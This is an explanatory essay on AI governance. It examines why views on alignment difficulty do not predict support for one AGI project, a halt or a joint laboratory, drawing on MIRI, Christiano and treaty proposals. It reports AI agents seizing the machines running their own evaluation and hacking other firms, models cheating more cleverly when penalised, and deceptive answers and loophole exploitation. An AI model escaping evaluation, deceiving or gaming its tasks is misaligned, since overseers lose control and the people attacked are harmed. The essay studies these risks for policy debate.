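# Why beliefs about alignment difficulty do not predict support for consolidating AGI development

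## Two views of alignment difficulty and the policies they seem to imply

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers worry about it most with superintelligence, which here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks that matter for power, such as science, engineering, persuasion and war. The leading AI companies aim first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, expects superintelligence to follow soon after, because computers rarely stay at human level for long once they have learned a task. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of the board game Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest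 within a year.

Alignment is a technical problem because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they can see those outputs much more easily than any goals behind them. Specialists divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a training target that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that target rather than a cruder substitute that might have scored just as well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, rewards a system for answers that human raters like. MIRI argues that this method fails once the work is too advanced for the raters to judge.

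Consolidation means reducing the number of projects that build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), in the extreme case to one. People's beliefs about alignment difficulty do not predict whether they support it, although those beliefs seem to imply a policy. Thinking that alignment is very hard seems to favor one careful project, while thinking that researchers can solve it step by step seems to favor many competing ones. People's positions differ from this pattern partly because "alignment is hard" can express three different beliefs.

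### Difficulty, continuity and speed

Difficulty in the plain sense means how much research alignment takes and how likely that research is to fail. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon, and they can easily imagine the technical work taking several generations of researchers. Others are less sure. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) argued that people mostly did not know how hard the problem was because society had put very little effort into it. He added that it might be very hard, and that humanity might fail even if it was easy.

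If alignment difficulty is continuous, problems appear in weaker systems first, and lessons learned there carry over to stronger ones. If it is discontinuous, methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system able to overpower people, so nobody can practice aligning that system beforehand. A continuous problem can still be very hard. Nuclear fusion has taken many decades, even though builders have learned something from each reactor that applies to the next.

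Speed is the calendar time AI takes to get from one level of ability to another. People conflate it with continuity because the field discusses both under the word "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, but which you still would not want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Clearly superhuman systems arrive within a year after that. Progress in the model is continuous, but four years is not long for a government to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

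The separation also appears in technical safety planning. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of one such plan, lists accelerating progress and approximate continuity as separate assumptions. Approximate continuity means that general capabilities will not leap ahead when computing power and research effort grow smoothly. If AI systems take over the research, though, research effort can grow very fast, and progress that is smooth relative to effort is then rapid in calendar time. OpenAI blurred this distinction when it announced that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objected that readers could not tell what "continuous" implied about the pace OpenAI expected.

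Even if a system's abilities grow in small steps, one of those steps can make it able to overpower people, so smooth growth does not settle how hard alignment is. Much of the dispute is about what developers can know before they take that step.

### Whether anyone can rehearse the decisive attempt

MIRI argues that developers can learn very little about how a superintelligence would behave by testing weaker systems. Engineers usually make things work by failing, finding out why and trying again, which requires surviving the failures. MIRI also argues that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. It compares the situation to deciding whether to give someone great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. You would learn nothing about what they would do with real power. Similarly, developers cannot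 learn how an AI system would behave if it had a real chance of taking over from a test in which it has none.

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* accepts that humanity must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but argues that researchers can still learn from experiments before it. They can build small models of the failures they fear and study deception in systems that are not yet good at it. Christiano wrote that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, but the scientific problem not so much harder. A company can build a profitable AI product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment before going further.

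In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024), a philosopher who writes on AI risk, discusses the moon landing, which worked the first time. Carlsmith explains that people manage such feats by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. The core worry about AI is that no safe setting is similar enough to the dangerous one. Carlsmith also notes that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over, and learn from that.

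The two sides can draw opposite lessons from the same evidence. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who expects deceptive behaviour to show up before AI systems are competent at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate. MIRI also expects the first deceptive systems to be clumsy, but fears that observers will therefore conclude that deception is no threat.

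OpenAI bases its safety work on the continuous view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a discontinuous world, where developers can prepare for the arrival of AGI only by treating today's systems with outsized caution, and a continuous one, where they make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it took the first view, and it now releases models in steps because it takes the second. In July 2026, the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that staff using a model trained for very long tasks had seen failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI says it paused access, used those failures to design new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is decent evidence that developers can find new failures while they are still able to respond. It is much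 weaker evidence about the case MIRI has in mind, because this system could not have prevented the pause.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano's record best illustrates that someone can hold one of the three beliefs without the others. He helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, later led safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, runs the Alignment Research Center, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. For years he was the best-known defender of gradual change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the "gradualist torch" passing to him with a 2018 essay, which defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even then he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued in part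 that a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner, because AI would already be changing the world well before superintelligence arrived.

Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano said, "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people as unable to stop them as a single person is to stop the US military. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the odds at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the odds are much better than that, because he does not expect developers to go quite that fast, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He has no quantitative model behind these estimates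 and calls all such numbers subjective opinions.

His estimates have nevertheless changed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. In a November interview, he put the one-year risk closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

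The speed of AI progress accounts for much of the change. Christiano said that his most obvious past error was underestimating it. He cited reports that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over six to twelve months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also judged AI to have brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, the picture is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

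In a September statement, which Raj reproduces in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" as well as speed. His lectures discuss at length an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the Hugging Face platform and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. He sees this as a small version of a takeover, though the agents had no ambition to take over completely. Here he reasons from a weaker system to a stronger one, as the continuous view recommends. But he also reports that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. So on his account the problems appear early, but the remedies may not carry over to stronger systems in time.

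Neither "continuous" nor "discontinuous" fits that view. The terms classify arguments better than they classify people. Carlsmith is about as hard to place, because he takes the single critical try seriously and also lists ways to learn before it.

### From difficulty to the number of projects

Discontinuity seems to imply that the world needs few AGI developers, and ideally one. The argument is that if nobody can rehearse the decisive attempt, whoever makes it needs a long time to prepare. Each additional developer would be another group that might try too early, and the fear of being beaten would shorten everyone's preparation.

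Continuity seems to imply the opposite policy, that the world should have many developers. If we can survive mistakes and learn from them, many teams trying different ideas will find the good ones sooner than a single team committed to one approach. Rivals can also expose each other's errors.

A toy calculation shows how similar the two inferences are. Suppose that each of *n* projects has the same chance *p* of some event, independently of the others. The chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 percent, this chance is 5 percent for one project and about 40 percent for ten. Ten projects are therefore far worse than one if the event is a fatal mistake, but far better if it is the discovery of an alignment method that everybody can copy. The figures are only illustrative, since real projects copy each other's errors and racing would change *p* itself. But the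 continuity dispute is largely about whether to expect a failure that ruins everyone or a success that helps everyone.

Getting from there to an actual policy takes more. Written out in full, the argument for one project has four premises:

1. One project could align a superintelligence if it did not have to hurry.
2. It would spend the slack on safety.
3. Outsiders would not race it.
4. The people in control of it would not abuse it.

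Only the first premise is about alignment, and extreme pessimism about alignment undermines even that one. If the problem is harder, a project needs more time but is also less likely to succeed with the time it gets. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would identify solutions that work, partly because so few people could tell a sound proposal from a merely plausible one and those people would have to be in charge.

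That last worry concerns the second premise. A project with a comfortable lead could use it for safety research, military applications, or getting further ahead. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, amid resignations and complaints from its co-leader, Jan Leike, that the company was giving safety work too few resources. The episode is limited evidence about how a sole project would behave, because OpenAI had competitors at the time. But it shows that a stated commitment to safety is a poor guide to how a project will allocate its computers and staff.

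When a cautious project stops because it sees danger, that alone does not stop incautious outsiders. Christiano particularly fears theft. If a developer pauses over a dangerous model and someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the developer is then level with a rival that is less able to proceed safely. Zvi agrees about theft but thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause. They disagree about security and the strength of foreign laboratories, and a view on alignment does not determine which side to take.

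The fourth premise concerns power concentration, in which a small group of people gains lasting control through privileged access to AI. Christiano raised this concern in 2022 as an objection to the idea that one laboratory might use an overwhelming advantage for a narrow purpose, such as restricting powerful computers everywhere. The same advantage would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. They would then have strong reason to race the laboratory or attack it, so doubts about the fourth premise are also reasons to doubt the third.

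Someone who is certain of the first premise and gives each of the other three an independent 50% chance would put the probability that all four hold at one in eight. Those three depend largely on trust, meaning how likely a person thinks it is that a government, company or agreement will do what a plan needs it to do.

### The options

One project or many is also too short a menu. The proposals that people defend fall into five broad types.

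| Option | Who builds frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody: states enforce an international stop, with no project exempt |
| Joint international laboratory | A single project that several states own or govern |
| National project | One government runs or directs its country's development; other countries may do the same |
| Several regulated projects | A handful of companies under common rules |
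| Open competition | Many independent developers, with competition, law and society's defences to restrain them |

These policies can't be neatly ordered by the number of projects they allow. A national project fully consolidates development within one country but may leave two or more projects racing each other worldwide. A halt allows no projects. Regulated companies may also face pacing, or limits on how fast they advance, which doesn't change the number of developers. In November, Christiano proposed a slower pace, more transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, none of which requires a single project. MIRI's argument about the critical try seems to lead most directly to one unhurried laboratory, but MIRI wants a halt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects fairly ordinary research to handle alignment, wants a government project.

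## MIRI's change from building AI itself to seeking a halt

MIRI set out to build superintelligence and now asks governments to stop everyone from building it. MIRI found alignment harder than it had hoped, but this explains only part of the change, because someone who thinks a botched superintelligence would kill everyone has reason both to build superintelligence first and to want nobody to try. MIRI has acted on both reasons at different times.

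### The plan to build it first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the institute's original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into alignment, which he called the Friendly AI problem, and concluded that the assumption was completely wrong. The institute made alignment its subject around 2003.

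MIRI still planned to build the AI itself. A small team would work out the theory, then build a self-improving AI that would shape the long-run future according to what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. According to a passage from about 2013, quoted in Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. This plan was extremely consolidated, since one private group would build a single system that would determine what every other developer could do.

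MIRI later narrowed its ambition. One commenter recalls, with some uncertainty, that around 2016 the target became a more limited "task AI" that would carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. People at MIRI discussed the example of melting all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. A task AI is less demanding to design than a system that governs the future, but whoever ran it would still have held extraordinary power.

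MIRI's research also changed. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent should reason and decide. In 2017 it began a push into new, engineering-heavy approaches and kept the results confidential by default. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The institute spent the next two years looking for another plan.

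### The turn to governments

MIRI settled on seeking a halt in 2023. That March, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. MIRI's 2024 update put policy and communications ahead of research. In a follow-up on communications, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, because it believed nothing less would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity.

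MIRI says it changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and gained hope in public persuasion. Until recently, it had thought an enforced international agreement would be so difficult to achieve that it had much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI. Then GPT-4 turned out to be more capable, and non-specialists reacted to the danger more sensibly, than some MIRI staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week, and the majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan.

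So MIRI had to change its view of governments as well as its view of alignment before it would seek a halt. In 2021 and 2022, it had lost faith in its research but still thought an agreement was hopeless, so it had, in effect, no plan.

Readers of the update disputed the technical half of this judgement. One argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar background assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail too. Similarly, physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. Inside MIRI, Lisa Thiergart recorded her dissent, arguing that the institute had most to offer through research in the longer run. One of MIRI's defenders conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise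 that nobody will solve alignment in time.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, accuses both men of being persistently unable to update their priors. This is hard to accept as a description of their strategy, since Yudkowsky has dropped more than one plan after working on it for years. It is a fairer criticism of their view of alignment, which has only grown more pessimistic.

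### Wei Dai's case against the original plan

Since 2004, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had argued against the plan to build Friendly AI. He says the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people had good enough arguments at the time to see this. He therefore rejects a possible defense of the plan, that nobody knew then how hard alignment would be, so the attempt was worth making in case it proved easy.

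The team would have had to settle disputed questions in philosophy, such as what makes a value correct, and then build a machine that acted on its answers for everyone. It would also have faced what Dai calls illegible safety problems, hidden flaws that a small group is unlikely to find and make clear to others. No such group could have become confident enough to justify switching the system on, so a cautious team would never have done it, which makes the plan pointless, and only a reckless team would have gone ahead. Success would have given a few people world-altering power that most of the world would not have entrusted to them had it known. Dai adds that the plan predictably drew others into the race. Shane Legg heard about AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind ten years later after Yudkowsky had made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel.

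Apart from the worry about hidden flaws, none of Dai's objections to a single private project depend on how hard alignment is, so a person could expect alignment to be easy and still reject the project for those reasons.

One commenter argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate, by separating Yudkowsky's attempt to build AI from his loud warnings about it. On this view, the talk and the introduction were at most part of the warnings, and DeepMind's founders probably expected that MIRI would never build anything powerful. This is a good answer to the charge that the plan to build AI itself sped up the race. It is a weaker defense of MIRI's overall record because, as the commenter allowed, the publicity may well have shortened the time to superintelligence.

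The same commenter accepted Dai's remaining complaints but thought them unavoidable, because a public, bureaucratic project would also improvise its ethics, overlook hidden flaws, leave key staff in a position to seize power, and impose a risk that most people do not want. The commenter expected such a project to turn out no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse. The commenter thought MIRI's plan was terrible but that every alternative was worse. Dai preferred to delay AI and first raise human intelligence, for instance through embryo selection, so that more capable people could do the work. The commenter doubted that this would help, because today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe.

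Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, objected to Dai's account of the history. Dai had first written that MIRI planned to build an AI "to take over the world", and changed the wording after the two discussed it. An organization can say that somebody should perform a pivotal act without planning to do it itself, and MIRI's years of confidential research make it difficult to establish how far it planned to act alone.

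Another participant maintained that if a team really had a solution, had checked it several times and had gone through a sane and moral process for governing it, the team should probably go ahead. Dai answered that experts in cryptography have published security proofs, and years later someone has found that a proof rested on a false assumption. Cryptography is simpler and much better understood than alignment, and its proofs get public review by people with every incentive to find mistakes. A small team working on alignment quickly and in secret has none of these advantages. Dai would want thousands of first-rate researchers to scrutinise a design for years or decades, and thinks it lucky that MIRI's ideas were so far from correct, because a design that was almost right might have destroyed the world.

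The cryptography example counts against more than MIRI's old plan. Any sole project that has to protect its methods from theft loses most of the outside review that would catch its errors, no matter who owns the project.

### Why not build it together?

The case for one unhurried laboratory assumes that it could find an alignment method that works. MIRI stopped believing this after 2020. Given its view that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, it then turned away from laboratories of every kind, because more time without a working method would only delay failure. In September 2025, MIRI considered a world where frontier development is confined to one project under tight international controls and banned everywhere else, and wrote that by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

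*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this position. It argues that an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can. Cooperation helps when each party holds part of an answer or when the parties are wasting effort in competition. It does not help when the knowledge does not exist, even if everyone agrees on the plan.

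The comparison assumes its most important point, that today's alignment research resembles alchemy more than early chemistry. The best support for this comes from MIRI's technical governance team. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point to much easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick models into producing output that developers try to block, and models give deceptive answers and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to stop them. Citing these failures is consistent with MIRI's claim that good behaviour in weak systems tells us little about strong ones, because failing at an easy version of a problem is evidence that you will fail at the hard version, even if success at the easy version may show nothing about the hard one. But the failures cannot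 show that the research is on the wrong track altogether, since young sciences also fail at easy things.

MIRI also worries that the head of a joint institute would think approving research is part of the job, or would hate to disappoint bright optimists with a promising proposal. Keeping the institute safe might mean refusing thousands of proposals, without exception, for decades, while the scientists promised a cure for cancer. According to the book's website, the operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in three earlier years before the fatal attempt in 1986, and NASA had postponed the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger three times, and in both cases another delay had become embarrassing.

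Two disasters are a small sample, and MIRI says it is less sure about bureaucracies than about machines. Drug regulators are often accused of the opposite fault, refusing too much, because people blame officials for approvals that go wrong, but those regulators don't develop the drugs they review. The disasters are better evidence against letting the organisation that builds a system decide whether it is safe to run, and an international project could in principle separate those roles.

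MIRI rejects the argument that even a flawed joint laboratory would at least end the race. In its view, the laboratory would have time to be careful only if a ban stopped everybody else, so the ban would end the race and the laboratory would add a group building what the ban exists to prevent. The logic is sound, but the political case is weaker, because states might accept a ban more readily if they had a share in a project, and a ban that lasts decades has more chances to collapse than one that covers a few years of joint work.

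A rough inequality shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *q* be the chance that a joint laboratory succeeds in aligning its superintelligence while a short ban holds. Let *r* be the chance of success after a long halt, *b* the chance that the halt collapses into a race, and *u* the chance of success in that race. The halt is the better choice when

(1 − *b*)*r* + *bu* > *q*.

Suppose *r* is 50 percent and *u* is 1 percent. Someone who puts *q* at 5 percent should prefer the halt unless the chance of collapse is above about 92 percent, but if they put *q* at 40 percent, they should prefer the laboratory once that chance passes about 20 percent. These invented numbers show how MIRI can call its policy a long shot and still favour it. The case for the halt depends on *r* being well above *q*, which may not be true if alignment is close to impossible, because decades of waiting may not help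 either.

MIRI's leaders have a reason to expect waiting to help. According to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first enhance human minds and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Others at MIRI are more hopeful about ordinary research. The book's website also recommends investing in the enhancement of adult intelligence, but says that people can support a shutdown without accepting this idea. MIRI's leaders now favor something close to the alternative that Dai recommended in 2004.

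### Four scenarios and their ratings

MIRI's most detailed comparison of the halt with other policies is in its May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The agenda describes four courses the world might take and rates the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each.

In the first scenario, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and eventually use it to impose a halt. In the US national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. Under "light-touch", private companies keep developing AI with limited regulation, as they do now. Under a "threat of sabotage", progress stays slow because states threaten to disrupt each other's projects.

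| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI judges that moving from several lightly regulated companies to one national project would leave the risk of losing control, the danger that worries it most, at "high". It expects the move to reduce misuse, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but to make war and "bad lock-in" more likely. Bad lock-in means that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

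These ratings are MIRI's own judgements on a three-step scale, not results from a survey or model, and Barnett and Scher present them as judgements. The layout of the comparison also favours the halt, because its low scores describe a halt that works. Barnett and Scher put the difficulty of bringing one about in a separate list of drawbacks, where they also concede that a halt is "not a complete strategy" and delays the benefits of AI. They don't rate a joint international laboratory, although that is the option closest to a halt in how much cooperation it needs. In June 2026 MIRI repeated, in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), that the halt was the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

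### What the draft agreement would do

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for a halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in most other countries, with security guarantees and access to permitted AI as incentives.

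**Limits on training.** The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed during a run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs of late 2025 took around 5 × 10^26, five hundred times the limit. The limit is cautious because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable systems.

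Members would locate and register existing AI chips, using customs and supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. They would move the chips into declared data centres and track new ones from the factory. An unmonitored site could hold no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Together these would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit is reasonably consistent with the limits on computation. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold in a week and the absolute ceiling in about two years.

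One reader of *New Report*, the post announcing the draft on the forum LessWrong, objected that such a cluster would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest existing training run, and suggested allowing about 64 chips. Someone replying from MIRI's side attributed most of the disagreement to their different targets. The reader wanted to keep people from reaching the 2025 frontier, while MIRI wants to keep them well below it.

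Compute limits fail in the long run if researchers keep finding ways to get more out of less compute. The draft therefore also restricts work on algorithms that advances toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. It exempts specific applications such as self-driving cars, and a whitelist sets out what people may do. According to the draft, enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This part of the draft is the least finished, and a co-author wrote on LessWrong that the team did not yet have good answers about the details.

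Verification under the draft agreement is designed for parties that distrust each other. Inspectors would check whether chips in monitored centres were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. In its summary of the agreement, MIRI stresses that participants would rely on existing state agencies and legal frameworks, as they do in arms control.

A country that stayed out of the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If it still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the attempt. The proposal treats this enforcement as indispensable. It estimates that an American pause alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

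The halt has no set end date and would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. The council could change the thresholds in the meantime. The standard in the 2025 research agenda is "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Neither document turns that standard into a test that a proposed system could pass or fail.

The 2025 draft would gather the world's advanced chips into known places and put two governments in charge of policing them, but it would forbid everyone, including those governments, from using the chips for a frontier training run. A joint laboratory would need much of the same inspection and coercion, but would use the chips to build AI. Someone can therefore support highly centralised enforcement and oppose centralised development without contradiction. The draft's enforcement is also less centralised than in MIRI's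 earlier version, which relied on a strong international authority. It leaves most of the verification to the main members, especially to American and Chinese intelligence.

### Whether governments could make a halt hold

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed leading arms control negotiators, doubt that governments will sign a treaty. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an emergency deal between Trump and Xi only after a rogue AI has killed many people, and says the technology to confidently verify Chinese compliance does not exist today.

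Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. They propose to build up to the full agreement in stages and to have a text ready for when leaders want one. MIRI now speaks of an "agreement" rather than a treaty, though one of its staff admits that the change is mostly rhetorical. An American president can conclude many agreements without a Senate vote, but a successor can drop them more easily than a treaty, which is a serious weakness if the agreement may have to last for decades. MIRI also keeps a memo of Chinese statements since 2017 that signal willingness to engage on AI governance. Such statements are easy to make, but MIRI's case does not depend on believing them, since the draft has each side check the other.

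MIRI argues that compliance with its proposed agreement could be verified because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This is persuasive for chips but much less so for ideas, which can't be detected through electricity use. The argument also gets weaker with time. MIRI's authors believed that the agreement would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that progress in capabilities or methods could undermine it.

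Other critics want strong international control but would keep developing AI under it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its version of this Plan A. In the LessWrong discussion, a supporter of Plan A said his side had run several wargames of a long shutdown, and the arrangement often broke down. He also argued that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research, because researchers benefit from experimenting on capable models and using them as assistants. He added that MIRI has no real plan for ending the halt. A defender of the draft replied that researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power, and that people who know more than we do should decide when to resume. The supporter then asked how that would differ from Plan A, since both would end with an international body approving development case by case.

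The supporter had a point. The two plans differ mainly in what the international body does in its first years, and the choice between them depends on whether AI systems can do useful alignment work before they become too dangerous to use. MIRI's sympathisers think that any system able to do the hard parts of that work is already untrustworthy. The wargames are a more direct problem for MIRI, though the supporter gave few details of how the arrangement failed. His own plan would also have to survive countries pulling out.

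A halt also gives a lot of power to whoever enforces it. Washington and Beijing would decide which research is legal, watch the people who do it, and act against countries that never consented. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some paths to authoritarian rule but think the present course creates more, and the research agenda accordingly rates lock-in under a halt as a medium risk. That comparison is reasonable, since a government that can close a data centre has far less power than one that owns a superintelligence. But the enforcers would still have access to chips, because a member that broke out of the agreement could seize the monitored data centres on its territory and start training. If the two governments agreed to relax the rules for themselves, smaller countries could do little about it. The design needs both governments to cooperate for decades while remaining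 suspicious enough to keep checking on each other.

### MIRI's view in the autumn of 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), posted on the book's first anniversary in September 2026, reviewed a year in which AI agents had gone from automating hours of programming to attacking companies. In March, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, agents began breaking loose within OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other firms, in the episode that also worried Christiano.

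In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares said that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which help with the fumes but do not make the potion work. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring, and thinks a deal between those two would be enough to stop everyone else. He doesn't believe there are decades left to negotiate it, but notes that countries in a crisis often reach agreements quickly.

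He also saw encouraging signs, including a remark by Xi Jinping about not losing control of the technology. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, lists others in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation with the same aim. These efforts are evidence that the idea has entered ordinary politics, but not that it is about to become law, since bills are easy to introduce and Miotti is an advocate.

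MIRI's draft also has some support from people who prefer other plans. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, lists it with the AI Futures Project's own Plan A as an international deal worth trying for. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

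## Proposals for a joint international laboratory

MIRI expects a joint international laboratory to fail because nobody has a working alignment method for it to apply. But Andrea Miotti, who like MIRI expects that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, has helped design two such laboratories. William MacAskill, a philosopher who thinks it more likely than he once did that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, has designed another. In all three plans, states ban or restrict frontier development elsewhere. The plans differ in what the laboratory may build and in what its designers fear.

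### MAGIC, a monopoly that might never build AGI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty organisation that would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory. Member states would prohibit all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that MIRI's draft agreement adopted two years later. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

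Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly partly because auditors usually examine a system after a developer has built it, which is too late if the system can improve quickly during training. They want people to supervise the work constantly and be able to abort a run, which is easier at one site than at dozens. *Taking control* (2023), a related set of policy proposals, adds that a worldwide cap on computation would let the consortium study how to control powerful AI without getting drawn into a race.

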